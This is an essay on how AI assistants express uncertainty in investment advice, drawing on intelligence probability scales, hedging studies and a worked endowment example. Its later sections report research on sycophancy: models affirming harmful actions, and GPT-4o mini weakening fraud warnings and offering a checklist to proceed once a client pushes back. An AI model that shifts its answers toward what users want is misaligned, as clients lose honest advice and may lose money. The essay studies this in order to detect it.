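### Scales for words

Intelligence analysts worked on this problem long before chatbots existed. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) describes an officer briefing colleagues on aerial photographs. The officer reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, says it is "almost certainly" military, and then says it is "possible" that its owners will fit it into a system of strategic bases. The briefing moves from a measurement to an inference to a conjecture, much as the battery reply does.

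Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office that wrote national estimates, wanted analysts to use a few expressions consistently and tie each one to a range of odds. "Probable", for example, would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. He did not succeed at the time. Today, according to the CIA's *Review War and Chance*, American estimates routinely include a glossary of probability words, and Canadian analysts have experimented successfully with plain numbers.

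The current American list of probability terms is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2015. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, has its own list.

| Expression | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
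| Roughly even chance (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 1–5% | 0–1% |

The two lists use different words for the endowment's 39% chance, which is "unlikely" in an intelligence report and "about as likely as not" in a climate report. If an assistant uses these words without a number, the client has to guess which list it is using, if any.

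Readers without a list disagree far more. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a CIA survey that found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other expressions. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, reports that people use "possible" for anything from 17 to 89%. The meaning also shifts with the stakes. People took "possible" to mean a higher chance for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. If the same holds for money, "a loss is possible" will sound more likely to a trustee when the loss is larger.

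Probability is the chance that a claim is true, and confidence is how sound the evidence for that probability is. Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, give the example of a fair coin, which most people would say has a 50% chance of landing heads, with high confidence. The endowment's 39%, a product of guesses, deserves low confidence. This difference affects what the client should do next, because two years of power prices could change the 39% a lot, while two years of watching a fair coin would not change the 50%.

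The IPCC separates likelihood from confidence. Its likelihood words have the ranges in the table, and a separate scale runs from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", depending on the quality and consistency of the evidence. American intelligence reports often blur the distinction. Friedman and colleagues describe a 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US election that listed fourteen probability terms but used none of them in its key judgments, which carried "high" or "moderate" confidence instead. The National Security Agency (NSA) had only moderate confidence that Vladimir Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the CIA had high confidence. A reader can't tell whether the NSA thought this less likely than the CIA did or only had weaker evidence for it.

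### What words cost

Vague wording contributed to the Bay of Pigs blunder in 1961. Before the invasion of Cuba, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%. Their written report to President Kennedy gave it "a fair chance of success". The author meant "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable.

Friedman and colleagues measured a milder loss, from rounding. They took 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments starting in 2011, and replaced the exact percentages with coarser ones, as if the forecasters had used words. Phrases like "we believe" sort claims into two groups, confidence levels into three, and official word lists into seven. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. The loss didn't depend on extreme probabilities, short horizons or the choice of scoring rule, and a broad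 range of forecasters could make finer distinctions than the words allow.

This was not obvious in advance. Forecasters tend to be overconfident, so rounding might have improved their accuracy by pulling extreme numbers back towards the middle.

The Brier score gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. Suppose a forecaster knows the true chance and picks the right word, and the reader assumes the middle of that word's range. If true chances are spread evenly across a range of width *w*, the rounding adds an average error of

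*w*²/12.

Rounding probabilities to the midpoints of two equal groups adds about 0.021 to the average squared error, while three groups add 0.009 and seven add 0.002. A misreading can add much more. If a writer means 30% and the reader understands 60%, the added error is (0.6 − 0.3)², or 0.09. Most of the benefit of giving a number may therefore come from preventing misunderstandings, which Friedman and colleagues did not measure.

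The finer distinctions can change a decision, though critics doubt that they mean anything. Friedman and colleagues quote one intelligence textbook's question about how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, beyond the analyst's greater conviction. A client whose break-even probability is 65% would decline at the first and invest at the second. The endowment's break-even probability was 40%, and the American definition of "unlikely" runs from 20 to 45%, so the trustees can't tell from the word alone whether the chance is above or below their break-even point.

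The tournament doesn't show that anyone can distinguish a 39% chance from a 41% chance ten years ahead. Its questions included whether China's economy would exceed a certain growth rate in a given quarter, a much shorter horizon than the endowment's. Ulmer and colleagues note that listeners tend to prefer numbers while speakers prefer words, and that people hear round numbers as approximate and non-round ones as exact. "Roughly 40%, and anything from 25% to 55% would be reasonable" therefore describes the endowment's chances better than "39%".

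### Whether a model's hedges carry information

A hedge helps the client only if the assistant hedges its weak claims more than its strong ones. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five open-weight models, the kind anyone can download, do this. The researchers asked 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one without the name or detail that the answer depended on. For instance, a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about the tribe of "this chief". Two raters marked the answers and coded their wording as hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely") or in between.

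The models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones, and their wording separated the two groups poorly, with an AUROC of 0.56. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has more cautious wording than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect hedging scores 1 and random hedging scores 0.5.

We can approximately reproduce the figure by treating every answer as either hedged or unhedged. Only the wrong answer is hedged in 0.247 × 0.889, or 22%, of pairs. In another 70%, either both answers are hedged or neither is, and half of those pairs count toward the score, for a total of 0.22 + 0.35 = 0.57. The score is low mainly because the wording in most pairs doesn't help the reader tell which answer is wrong.

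Hedges are informative, because hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time. Missing hedges are the bigger problem, because answers without one were still wrong 40.2% of the time.

The models also rarely mentioned their assumptions. When a question lacked a necessary detail, they asked for it or declined to answer 33.7% of the time and guessed the rest of the time. Only 5.7% of the attempted answers stated what the model had assumed or mentioned the missing detail. The endowment's question has similar gaps, since the endowment didn't specify which fund it meant or how long the offer would stay open.

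This was a harsh test in some ways. The models were told to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging, and the raters didn't count "likely" as a hedge. The results may not hold for the leading commercial models, none of which were tested.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how nine models describe uncertainty they have been given. Each model received 100 simulated estimates of the chance of an event such as a flood. It then picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how uncertain the estimate was. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether its stronger phrases went with higher numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but only 0.37 on uncertainty, where no model scored above 0.40. Giving the models the exact underlying values didn't help.

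The uncertainty result is weaker than it looks. Under the test's settings, even the most uncertain estimates had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points, so "highly uncertain" arguably never applied. The score also penalises a model for leaving phrases unused. When the researchers scored the phrases against the spread of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Most of the other models were small, and newer ones may do better. For now, a client is safer asking for a range than relying on a phrase such as "somewhat uncertain".

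A model's hedges can also depend on who seems to be asking. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different imagined settings. With no setting, most models expressed uncertainty in words, in numbers, or not at all. When they played a citizen answering a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. How well their stated uncertainty matched their accuracy also varied a lot between settings.

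Asking directly for a probability may work better than reading the hedges. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), GPT-4.1 picked out puzzle pieces from a person's descriptions and chose correctly 53% of the time. The internal probabilities behind its choices averaged 97%, but when the researchers asked it separately how likely each piece was, it gave its own choice 55% on average, close to its real accuracy. However, these stated probabilities only weakly separated its correct choices from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.65).

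### How readers respond

Researchers need to know the right answer to show that people trusted an AI too much. The experiments on readers therefore use trivia, puzzles and finance exercises. They show how people react to wording but can't show which wording leads to better ten-year decisions.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual participants hard geography questions with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. There were 45 participants each for French, German and Japanese, and each person worked half in that language and half in English. On average, they relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time.

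Whether that is too much depends on the model. In a separate test in English, strongly worded answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o were wrong 11% of the time, so relying on them would often be sensible. Those from a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, were wrong 38% of the time. A reader can't tell from the words "it's definitely" alone which kind of model wrote the answer.

The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, perhaps because Japanese speakers hedge so routinely that a hedge conveys little doubt. Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones, so the plain "will" in the battery reply is probably at least as persuasive as "definitely" would have been.

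Merely having an AI answer available can change people's judgment. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong.

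In one experiment, people without the AI declined 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. When accuracy was not paid for, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without the AI and 9.2% with it. In one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. The drop in declining was similar when the AI's advice appeared automatically. Small payments helped a little. In one experiment, when participants gained or lost ten cents per answer, AI users declined 8% of the questions, up from 2%. People with the same payments and no AI declined 41%.

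Marcoccia and colleagues go too far in arguing that, because the advice was usually wrong, people can't have been delegating sensibly. Someone who didn't know that the questions had been chosen to make the AI fail could reasonably expect it to be right, and without payments a wrong answer cost nothing. The endowment's trustees are in a similar position, because they can't tell whether the assistant knows much about storage returns. A trustee who was ready to say "we don't know enough yet" may forget that option after reading four fluent sentences, so the assistant should mention it.

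The assistant could also withhold advice when it has nothing useful to add. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions and never learned whether they had chosen well. One group's AI advised on every decision. The other group's AI displayed "No advice available" for two of the first six, and participants were told that it gave advice when its input would be beneficial. Both AIs then advised in the same way on the last two decisions.

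People who rated their own financial skill highly accepted the final advice 38.2% of the time from the constant adviser and 53.3% of the time from the selective one. They also reported less mental effort with the selective adviser. Everyone else accepted the final advice 73.4% of the time from the constant adviser and 68.1% from the selective one, a difference that could be due to chance.

Trustees probably resemble the first group, so they may be more willing to accept advice from an assistant that admits its limits. But the selective adviser gained acceptance without being any more reliable, since the researchers picked the skipped decisions at random and the advice was equally good in both groups. A real assistant could also gain acceptance it doesn't deserve. A refusal is more trustworthy when it includes a reason the client can check, such as "I found no survey of investors", than when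 it is only "No advice available".

### When everything is hedged

The clearest evidence on misplaced hedges comes from a second experiment by Poelitz and colleagues. After reading a conversation in which a person told an AI which puzzle pieces to place, the 210 participants said whether they would accept the AI's latest move. The AI was right about 36% of the time. The table shows the results for participants who couldn't see the puzzle board.

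| What participants read | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted right moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's usual message | 78% | 79% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The description, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| The description, with hedges where the AI was unsure | 50% | 60% |

The researchers placed the hedges in the third row themselves, knowing which moves were wrong. Those hedges made people much more careful about wrong moves and only slightly more careful about right ones. The AI's own hedges increased caution less for wrong moves and more for right ones. When the AI hedged moves that were right, participants accepted them 49% of the time, compared with 87% when the same moves had no hedge. The differences between the second and fourth rows are too uncertain to prove that the AI's own hedges were worse than none, but the hedges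 weren't a clear improvement.

The second row needed no hedging because once people knew exactly which piece the AI had placed, they could compare it with the instructions. In long-range advice, an assistant can give the client a similar chance to check by naming the data series, the forecaster and the date.

A general disclaimer, such as "all forecasts are uncertain", is the extreme case of a badly placed hedge. When a reader sees a hedge, the odds that the claim is wrong change by a factor of

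P(hedge | wrong) / P(hedge | right).

In the data from Sadi and colleagues, that factor is 0.247/0.111, or about 2.2. About 44% of all the attempted answers were wrong, which is odds of 0.8 to 1. Multiplying by 2.2 gives odds of about 1.8 to 1, or the 64% reported earlier. If an assistant hedges every claim, both probabilities are 1, the factor is 1, and the reader's odds don't change. Here is the battery reply in that style:

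> Battery costs may keep falling, and many investors might see storage as important. Early investors could earn good returns, although all forecasts are uncertain. A 15% commitment may be worth considering.

This version is more modest than the original and even less useful. The trustees can't tell that the costs have a measured history while the returns are a guess, because both are now hedged with "may" or "could". The wording protects the adviser, since nothing that happens in the next ten years could prove it wrong. Ulmer and colleagues note that people sometimes hedge for this reason, to avoid the social consequences of a mistake.

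An assistant giving long-range advice can't know which of its claims are wrong, but it can find out what each one is based on and hedge accordingly. It can mark the claim about early investors as a guess now, without waiting until 2036 to see whether it comes true. Hedging this way is cruder than the hedging in the puzzle experiment, because a guess can be right and a claim based on a trend can be wrong. None of these experiments tested whether marking the basis improves decisions, so the case for it depends on the argument that a client can't question a guess that looks like a fact.

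### The endowment's answer, rewritten

To rewrite the reply, the assistant first has to separate claims that share a sentence.

| Original wording | What it contains | What the client needs |
|---|---|---|
| Costs have "been falling quickly and will keep falling" | A measurement and a trend extrapolation | The rate, the period and a range for the forecast |
| "Investors regard storage as essential" | A consensus view with no source | A named group and a date, or an admission that there is none |
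| Early investors "will secure the best sites and earn strong returns" | Two guesses | A separate reason to believe each one |
| A 15% commitment is "reasonable" | A recommendation | The probability it requires and what happens if the endowment waits |

The third row is the easiest to miss. Early investors may well get the first choice of sites, and a trustee who agrees with that may also accept the claim that returns will be strong. But a good site can still lose money if evening power prices fall.

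Ordinary phrases can then show what each claim is based on. "If that continues" introduces a trend extrapolation, "BloombergNEF's analysts expect" introduces somebody's view, and "my guess" introduces speculation. "Guess" is clearer than "speculation" when talking to an investor, because in finance "speculation" also means buying something in the hope that its price will rise. "I put the chance at roughly 40%" is more honest than "there is a 40% chance", which sounds as though somebody had measured it. Ulmer and colleagues cite evidence that people find the impersonal form more trustworthy, which is a good reason not to use it for a guess.

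The answer below uses the invented cost trend, probabilities and break-even figure from earlier sections, and a real BloombergNEF forecast.

> I would not commit the 15% now, but I would look again at the end of 2028. Over the past ten years, the cost of a battery project has fallen by an average of 9.5% a year. If that continues, projects will be about 63% cheaper in ten years, though judging by past forecasts of this kind, the result could be anything from 95% cheaper to almost three times today's cost. BloombergNEF's analysts, working from 2025 figures, expect the lifetime cost of stored power to fall 25% by 2035. I found no survey of what investors think. Cheaper batteries may not make you money, because they also attract competitors, who could narrow the gap between midday and evening power prices. That is my own reasoning, and I have no data on how far the gap will shrink. The idea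 that early investors will do best is a guess. I put this fund's chance of beating a stock index over ten years at roughly 40%, and anything from 25% to 55% would be reasonable. You would need about 57% to justify investing now, which is above my whole range. This assumes that you could invest in three years and still get half the gain. It would be worth asking the manager for evidence that good sites are running out, because waiting would then cost more and I would reconsider. If the price gap has shrunk by more than a quarter by the end of 2028, I would probably advise against investing at all; otherwise, the case for investing will be stronger.

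The recommendation in this answer is firm even though the forecast is vague, because every probability in the range leads to the same advice. If only a tenth of the gain were left for late investors, the threshold would be 43%, which is inside the range, and the assistant would have to tell the trustees that the decision is close.

### Too long and too timid?

One objection to all this is that clients want an answer, and labels bury it. The rewritten answer is indeed more than four times as long as the original. But the phrases that mark the basis of each claim add only about twenty words. Most of the extra length comes from the cost range, the option of waiting and the signs to watch for, which the trustees would need in any case. A client in a hurry could have this instead:

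> I would not commit the 15% now. The case for it depends on a guess that early investors will do best. I put the fund's chance of beating a stock index at roughly 40%. If you could wait three years and still get half the gain, you would need a chance of about 57% to justify investing now.

This is slightly shorter than the original reply and still identifies the guess that matters most. An assistant needs to mark only the claims that would change the decision if they were wrong.

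As for timidity, the original's "reasonable way to take part in this growth" is a weaker recommendation than "I would not commit the 15% now". Doubt about a premise should weaken the advice only when it could change the decision. Well-placed doubt may not put readers off much, either. In the puzzle experiment, well-placed hedges lowered acceptance of correct moves by only about five percentage points.

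The objection has some force, because some clients will prefer an adviser who sounds sure. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which confident speakers were more persuasive at first but lost credibility once listeners learned that they were wrong, while people who hedged kept more of their listeners' trust. With ten-year advice, clients would learn of the error a decade later, if at all. An assistant could therefore lose the client this week by admitting that it is guessing, but may never lose credibility for telling the trustees that storage is a sure thing.

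## When the client wants a particular answer

Suppose the chair of the endowment's investment committee has just toured a battery site and writes, "We're excited about storage and ready to commit the 15%. Does that sound right?" The message contains no new evidence about the fund. If the assistant still raises its estimate of success from 40% to 60%, the estimate passes the 57% needed to justify investing now, and its advice changes to investing now. Researchers use the term sycophancy for shifting an answer towards what the user seems to want without a reason in the evidence.

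### How training on approval teaches agreement

After a language model has learned to predict text, many developers train it further on human preferences. *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?* (Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray, 2026) describes the usual steps. People rank several answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings, and the developer then adjusts the language model to favour answers that the reward model scores highly. If the rankers like answers that support the user's view, the language model learns to give such answers.

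In a common version of the method, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another is

1 / (1 + *e*^−*g*),

where *g* is the gap between the two answers' scores. Suppose raters add one point for agreeing with the user and take off three for an error they notice. If the question is about last year's battery prices, a flattering wrong answer scores two points less than an accurate one that disagrees, and raters prefer it only 12% of the time. If the question is about prices in 2036, no rater can notice the error. The flattering answer is now one point ahead, and raters prefer it 73% of the time. The point values are invented, but the problem is general: approval rewards agreement most when nobody can check the answer.

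When a judgment can't be verified, clients also can't catch sycophancy by checking the answer. If an assistant tells one trustee that battery prices fell last year and another that they rose, either trustee can look up the prices and find the error. But if it tells a keen trustee that storage will probably succeed and a doubtful one that it will probably fail, both answers are plausible, and both trustees may come to the next meeting more certain than before.

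Client satisfaction won't expose the problem either. *High-Stakes Personalization* (Sawant, 2026), a position paper by the builder of an AI investment assistant, cites a study in which people preferred extroverted AI advisers even when they gave worse advice.

### Fitting the advice to the client

Good advisers give different clients different advice, even when their forecast is the same. Suppose two endowments are each considering an investment that they can't postpone, and the assistant gives both investments a 45% chance of success. The first endowment has plenty of spare cash and a break-even probability of 40%, so it can invest. The second would have to cut scholarships after a loss, which raises its break-even probability to 50%, so it should decline.

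Language models can do this kind of tailoring. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, asked 32 models for portfolios to suit 64 investor profiles. The models generally took account of important characteristics such as the client's attitude to risk, and the study found no evidence of discrimination by gender. But *AI Financial Advice*, which tested the newer GPT-5.2, found that the model recommended different shareholdings to men and women. Two-thirds of the difference arose because men and women wrote different prompts, which may reflect different goals. The other third came from gender labels attached to identical prompts. If a label stands in for something relevant, such as life expectancy, the assistant should give that reason and let the client question it.

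A client's opinion can also be evidence. If trustees feel excited about 60% of the investments that later succeed and 50% of those that fail, their excitement should raise a 40% estimate to about 44%. To justify 60%, excitement would have to be 2.25 times as common before successes as before failures, which seems a lot to expect from a site tour. The assistant can ask what lies behind the excitement:

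> My estimate is still roughly 40%. If you think the chance is 60%, investing now makes sense on the figures we've been using, so it matters why we disagree. Did you learn anything on the visit about the fund's contracts or what it paid for its sites? A signed ten-year contract for evening power would raise my estimate, but a well-run site would raise it only a little.

This leaves the decision with the trustees. They can rely on their own forecast, but they can't mistake it for the assistant's.

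### Enthusiasm for a fraud

Some of the most prominent evidence of sycophancy concerns personal conduct. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) summarises a study by Cheng and colleagues of 11 leading models and 2,405 people. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people would, even when the actions involved harm or deception. If people would affirm 40 of every 100 actions, the models would affirm about 60. Sycophantic answers also made people less inclined to be considerate towards others and more likely to keep using the model.

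People can reasonably disagree about a quarrel between friends. Powdthavee tested whether models also give in when an investment is plainly fraudulent by giving seven of them, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, twelve investment offers. Three were ordinary, such as an S&P 500 index fund, and three were risky but legitimate, such as a property fund that borrows heavily. The other six were frauds. Some promised impossible returns, such as 15% a month, which compounds to about 435% a year. Others copied schemes that regulators have identified as fraud, and the subtlest reported implausibly good returns in both rising and falling markets.

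The client asked for an honest assessment in half of the 3,360 conversations and began by expressing enthusiasm in the other half. GPT-4o rated each warning from 0 (none) to 5 (an unambiguous fraud warning). Another 1,201 participants, all American adults, played the adviser in the same scenarios.

The models' fraud warnings averaged 4.64 with enthusiastic clients and 4.57 with neutral ones. The difference is negligible, and its direction is the opposite of what Powdthavee had predicted, which was that enthusiasm would weaken the warnings. The table shows how often advisers endorsed each type of investment in their first answer.

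| Investment | AI models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Risky but legitimate | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Fraudulent | 0% | 13–14% |

The models' zero is a good result, but some of their success against fraud may come from a reluctance to endorse anything, since they endorsed ordinary index and bond funds less than half the time (first row). They almost never warned against those funds, though, so they could still tell the investments apart. The study compared the models with members of the public, mostly with good financial literacy, so it doesn't show that the models beat professional advisers.

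### When the client keeps pushing

The client then sent up to two more messages, with arguments such as "I've done my research" or "other people have invested". This affected some models much more than others. After the first of these messages, GPT-4o mini's fraud warnings weakened by 2.33 points, from strong warnings to moderate caution. In one conversation it dropped its warning completely and gave the client a checklist for going ahead. Llama 3.3's warnings weakened by 0.79 points and GPT-4o's by 0.52, while those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly stronger. The type of argument made little difference.

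Models switched to endorsing an investment they had not endorsed at first in only 9 of 3,350 observations. But an assistant can weaken its warning a great deal without recommending the investment, and an eager client could easily take a checklist as permission to invest.

People were more likely than the models to drop a warning under pressure. By their own account, 16 to 26% of people who had warned about a fraud stopped doing so, depending on the type of fraud and how the client had opened the conversation. The models stopped in 0 to 8% of conversations. The size of this gap is uncertain because GPT-4o, judging people's written replies to enthusiastic clients, put their rate at only 4 to 12%, although it had to exclude many replies that contained no usable advice.

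GPT-4o was also one of the seven models tested, which makes it an awkward choice of judge. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated 250 of the responses, and its ratings largely agreed with GPT-4o's. The models were released in 2024 and 2025, so the ranking may not apply to current assistants. The differences between models are still a good reason to test the particular assistant a client uses. Its instructions matter too. When Powdthavee told models to maximise user satisfaction, every response still contained a warning, but the warnings were 0.44 points weaker.

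### Questions that arithmetic can't settle

A model can reject a promise of 15% a month with a calculation, but not the storage fund, which is closer to the risky but legitimate investments in the study. The models disagreed more about those investments than about the frauds. On frauds, the average warning ranged from 4.37 for GPT-4o mini to 4.87 for Claude. On the risky investments, Gemini averaged 1.93 and Claude 3.60, a gap more than three times as wide.

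That gap isn't evidence of sycophancy, because the models differed before anyone pressured them and nobody can say exactly how strong a warning a risky property fund deserves. The main tests of enthusiasm and pressure covered only the frauds. Powdthavee suggests that training against causing harm may have overridden the tendency to agree, and accepts that wishful clients may have more influence in ambiguous cases. A legitimate fund that might disappoint its investors is much less obviously harmful, so that training may have less effect.

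Some evidence goes against this worry. The subtlest frauds drew weaker warnings at first, but pressure did not weaken those warnings any faster than the others. The study had only two scenarios for each type of fraud, though, so it could easily have missed a difference.

In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) had participants discuss one of their own misconceptions with a chatbot. In 27.6% of cases, the participant's belief in the misconception strengthened by at least five points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 10.8% among people who did an unrelated task and about 20% among those who wrote down their own reasons. The chatbot had no instruction to correct anyone. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly about common misconceptions, it sometimes agreed and sometimes disagreed with the same statement.

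A chatbot instructed to correct the misconception reduced belief in it by about 49 points. That remedy requires someone who knows the right answer, and no one yet knows it for a ten-year forecast. An assistant told to change the trustees' minds could talk them out of a good investment as persuasively as a bad one. It would be safer for the trustees to ask for the strongest argument on each side.

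Balasubramaniam and colleagues studied predictions, which are closer to the endowment's problem. They had a small model, Mistral 7B, reply to posts about individual stocks from the Reddit forum r/wallstreetbets, and compared its replies with the ones people had posted. To measure a reply's effect, they had a language model estimate the chance that the stock would rise, first from the post alone and then from the post and reply together. On average, an AI reply raised the estimate by about 3 percentage points, while a human reply lowered it by about 23.

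Agreement alone can't explain this gap. The AI replies were more optimistic than people's replies even to posts predicting a fall, where a model that simply agreed more than people do would have been gloomier. The model seems to have been optimistic by default. Telling it to answer as a professional investor removed only about 14% of the gap.

People on that forum may be unusually harsh, which would make the AI seem more optimistic than it is. Comparing two versions of the model avoids that problem, and the version trained to act as an assistant was consistently more optimistic than the one trained only to predict text. Human rankings may not be the cause, because the assistant version also differed in other ways, such as its chat format. Mistral 7B is also far weaker than today's leading assistants.

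### Clients who look for confirmation

A client can get a one-sided answer from an even-handed assistant by asking a one-sided question. *The double-edged mind* (Damm, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) reports an investment experiment with 374 people. According to LeCompte's *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research*, participants first chose between a stock fund, a similar fund with environmental and social criteria, and cash, knowing only the investments' names. They then reconsidered with a search engine, a chatbot or no extra help.

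Damm and colleagues found that people with a chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay invested. Even though the chatbot was unbiased, people could also use it to confirm and strengthen beliefs that the researchers had given them for the experiment. Those beliefs didn't come from any knowledge of the market, so the extra confidence is hard to justify. A trustee who asks "What are the best reasons to invest in storage?" can get an accurate list and never ask for the reasons against. An assistant should answer that question, then add the one consideration most likely to change the decision.

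Baldinger provides the best evidence that assistants don't just tell investors what they want to hear. The study linked conversations on an American investment platform to the users' trades, and compared changes in purchases among investors who adopted the assistant at different times. After adoption, the share of new purchases going to index funds rose by 7.6 percentage points from roughly a third. Baldinger estimates that better diversification added 0.43 percentage points a year to expected return for the same risk, and 1.01 points for investors who had been least diversified.

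The investors had not been asking for this advice. According to Gupta, they asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of prompts, but the assistant recommended one in 18% of its answers. A change on the platform also suggests that the recommendations caused the purchases. In December 2025 it rewrote the assistant's standing instructions to encourage specific recommendations, and the fund share of purchases rose by eight points. It fell by eight points after the platform reversed the change. (A company that can move clients into index funds this way could also move them into something less suitable.)

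Damm and Baldinger's results are compatible, because an assistant can push the average investor towards index funds and still help a determined one to confirm a favourite idea. When investors mentioned no particular stock, about 90% of the assistant's buy recommendations were for funds. Its responses to investors who already favour a stock would be a better test of sycophancy. The assistant could also fall back on index funds because they are a standard recommendation in finance, whereas there is no equally familiar answer for a ten-year commitment to grid batteries.

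Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, found almost the opposite of Baldinger's result. Their models recommended poorly diversified portfolios, chosen mainly by how much media attention companies received. This may be because the researchers asked for stocks that would beat a market index, according to the website Altiorem's summary of the paper. Preliminary tests had found that wording and tone made no difference, but the goal of beating the index probably did. A good adviser would first question whether picking stocks is likely to achieve that goal. Similarly, a client who asks "Which storage fund should we choose?" skips the question of whether the endowment should invest in storage at all.

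### Asking as a believer, a skeptic and a neutral party

A client can test an assistant for sycophancy without waiting ten years by asking the same question in separate conversations as someone who believes in storage, someone who doubts it and someone with no opinion. All three versions should give the same facts and the same definition of success. They should also state that the client has read only the manager's brochure, so that the assistant has no reason to treat the client's opinion as expert. *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (2026) uses a related test for financial misinformation, checking whether models judge the same claim differently in different scenarios.

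The test should change one thing at a time.

| What changes in the message | Forecast | Recommended amount |
|---|---|---|
| The client's opinion: "We're convinced" or "We doubt it" | Should stay the same | Should stay the same |
| The client's goals or finances: "A loss would mean cutting scholarships" | Should stay the same | May change |
| The evidence: "The fund has a ten-year contract for evening power" | May change | May change |

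The forecast and the recommendation need separate checks, because one can change without the other. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed models irrelevant images before asking them to choose between a safe and a risky investment. Positive images made them choose the risky one 16.8 percentage points more often but hardly changed the probability they gave that it was good, so a test of the probabilities alone would have missed the effect.

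Answers also vary by chance, so the client needs to repeat each version. Suppose the stated probabilities have a standard deviation of five percentage points from one run to the next. For a three-point gap between the believer's and skeptic's averages to reach two standard errors, the client needs

2 × 5 × √(2/*n*) = 3,

or about 23 runs of each version. That is an afternoon's work.

The size of the gap shows how far the client's opinion sways the assistant. Balasubramaniam and colleagues explain their results with a model's default view, the weight it gives the user's view and how decisively it expresses the result. Leaving out decisiveness, a simple version of the idea is

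*q* = (1 − *s*)*d* + *su*,

where *q* is the probability the assistant states, *d* is its default, *u* is the client's own estimate and *s* is the weight it gives that estimate. Suppose the believer claims a 90% chance of success and the skeptic 10%, and the assistant answers 60% and 28%. The answers differ by 32 points and the opinions by 80, so *s* is 0.4. The neutral client, who gives no estimate, hears the default of 40%. Only the believer gets a figure above the 57% needed to invest now.

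One message may not reveal the problem, as GPT-4o mini's fading warnings showed. The tester should also push back two or three times, perhaps with "Our whole board disagrees with you", and see whether the forecast changes without new evidence. Comparing the risks mentioned in each answer also helps, because the assistant could keep the number at 40% and still leave the bad news out of its answer to the believer.

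An assistant can pass all of these tests and still be wrong. If it answers 65% whatever the client's opinion, the believer, the skeptic and the neutral client will all conclude that they should invest now, even if 65% is too high. The optimism that Balasubramaniam and colleagues found on posts predicting a fall is this kind of error. To catch it, the endowment has to compare the neutral answer with something outside the conversation, such as how often similar funds have beaten a stock index.

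## What disclosure rules ask of advisers

Human advisers already work under rules about how to present forecasts. An analyst who publishes a share recommendation in the European Union must separate facts from opinions, and American brokers may project an investment's returns only in a few settings. An AI assistant could follow most of these rules even where the law doesn't require it.

### Separating facts from opinions

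The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/958* (2016) is the European rule that comes closest to requiring a label for the basis of a claim. It applies to people who produce investment recommendations for the public. They must distinguish facts from interpretations, estimates and opinions, name their important sources, and flag any whose reliability is in doubt. They must also clearly label every projection, forecast and price target and state the main assumptions behind it. The recommendation must show the date and time they finished it.

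Investment firms and professional analysts must also summarise their valuation method, explain what "buy" means and what period it covers, and point out any change from a recommendation they made in the previous twelve months. Every quarter they must publish what proportion of their recommendations were "buy", "hold" and "sell".

The European Commission says the regulation on investment recommendations is meant to ensure that they are presented objectively, clearly and accurately, and that conflicts of interest are disclosed. Finansinspektionen, the Swedish regulator, says in its summary *Investment recommendations* that the aim is to give everyone a fair chance to study and act on recommendations. The regulation is part of EU law on market abuse, so it also guards against people moving a share price by presenting a hope as a fact.

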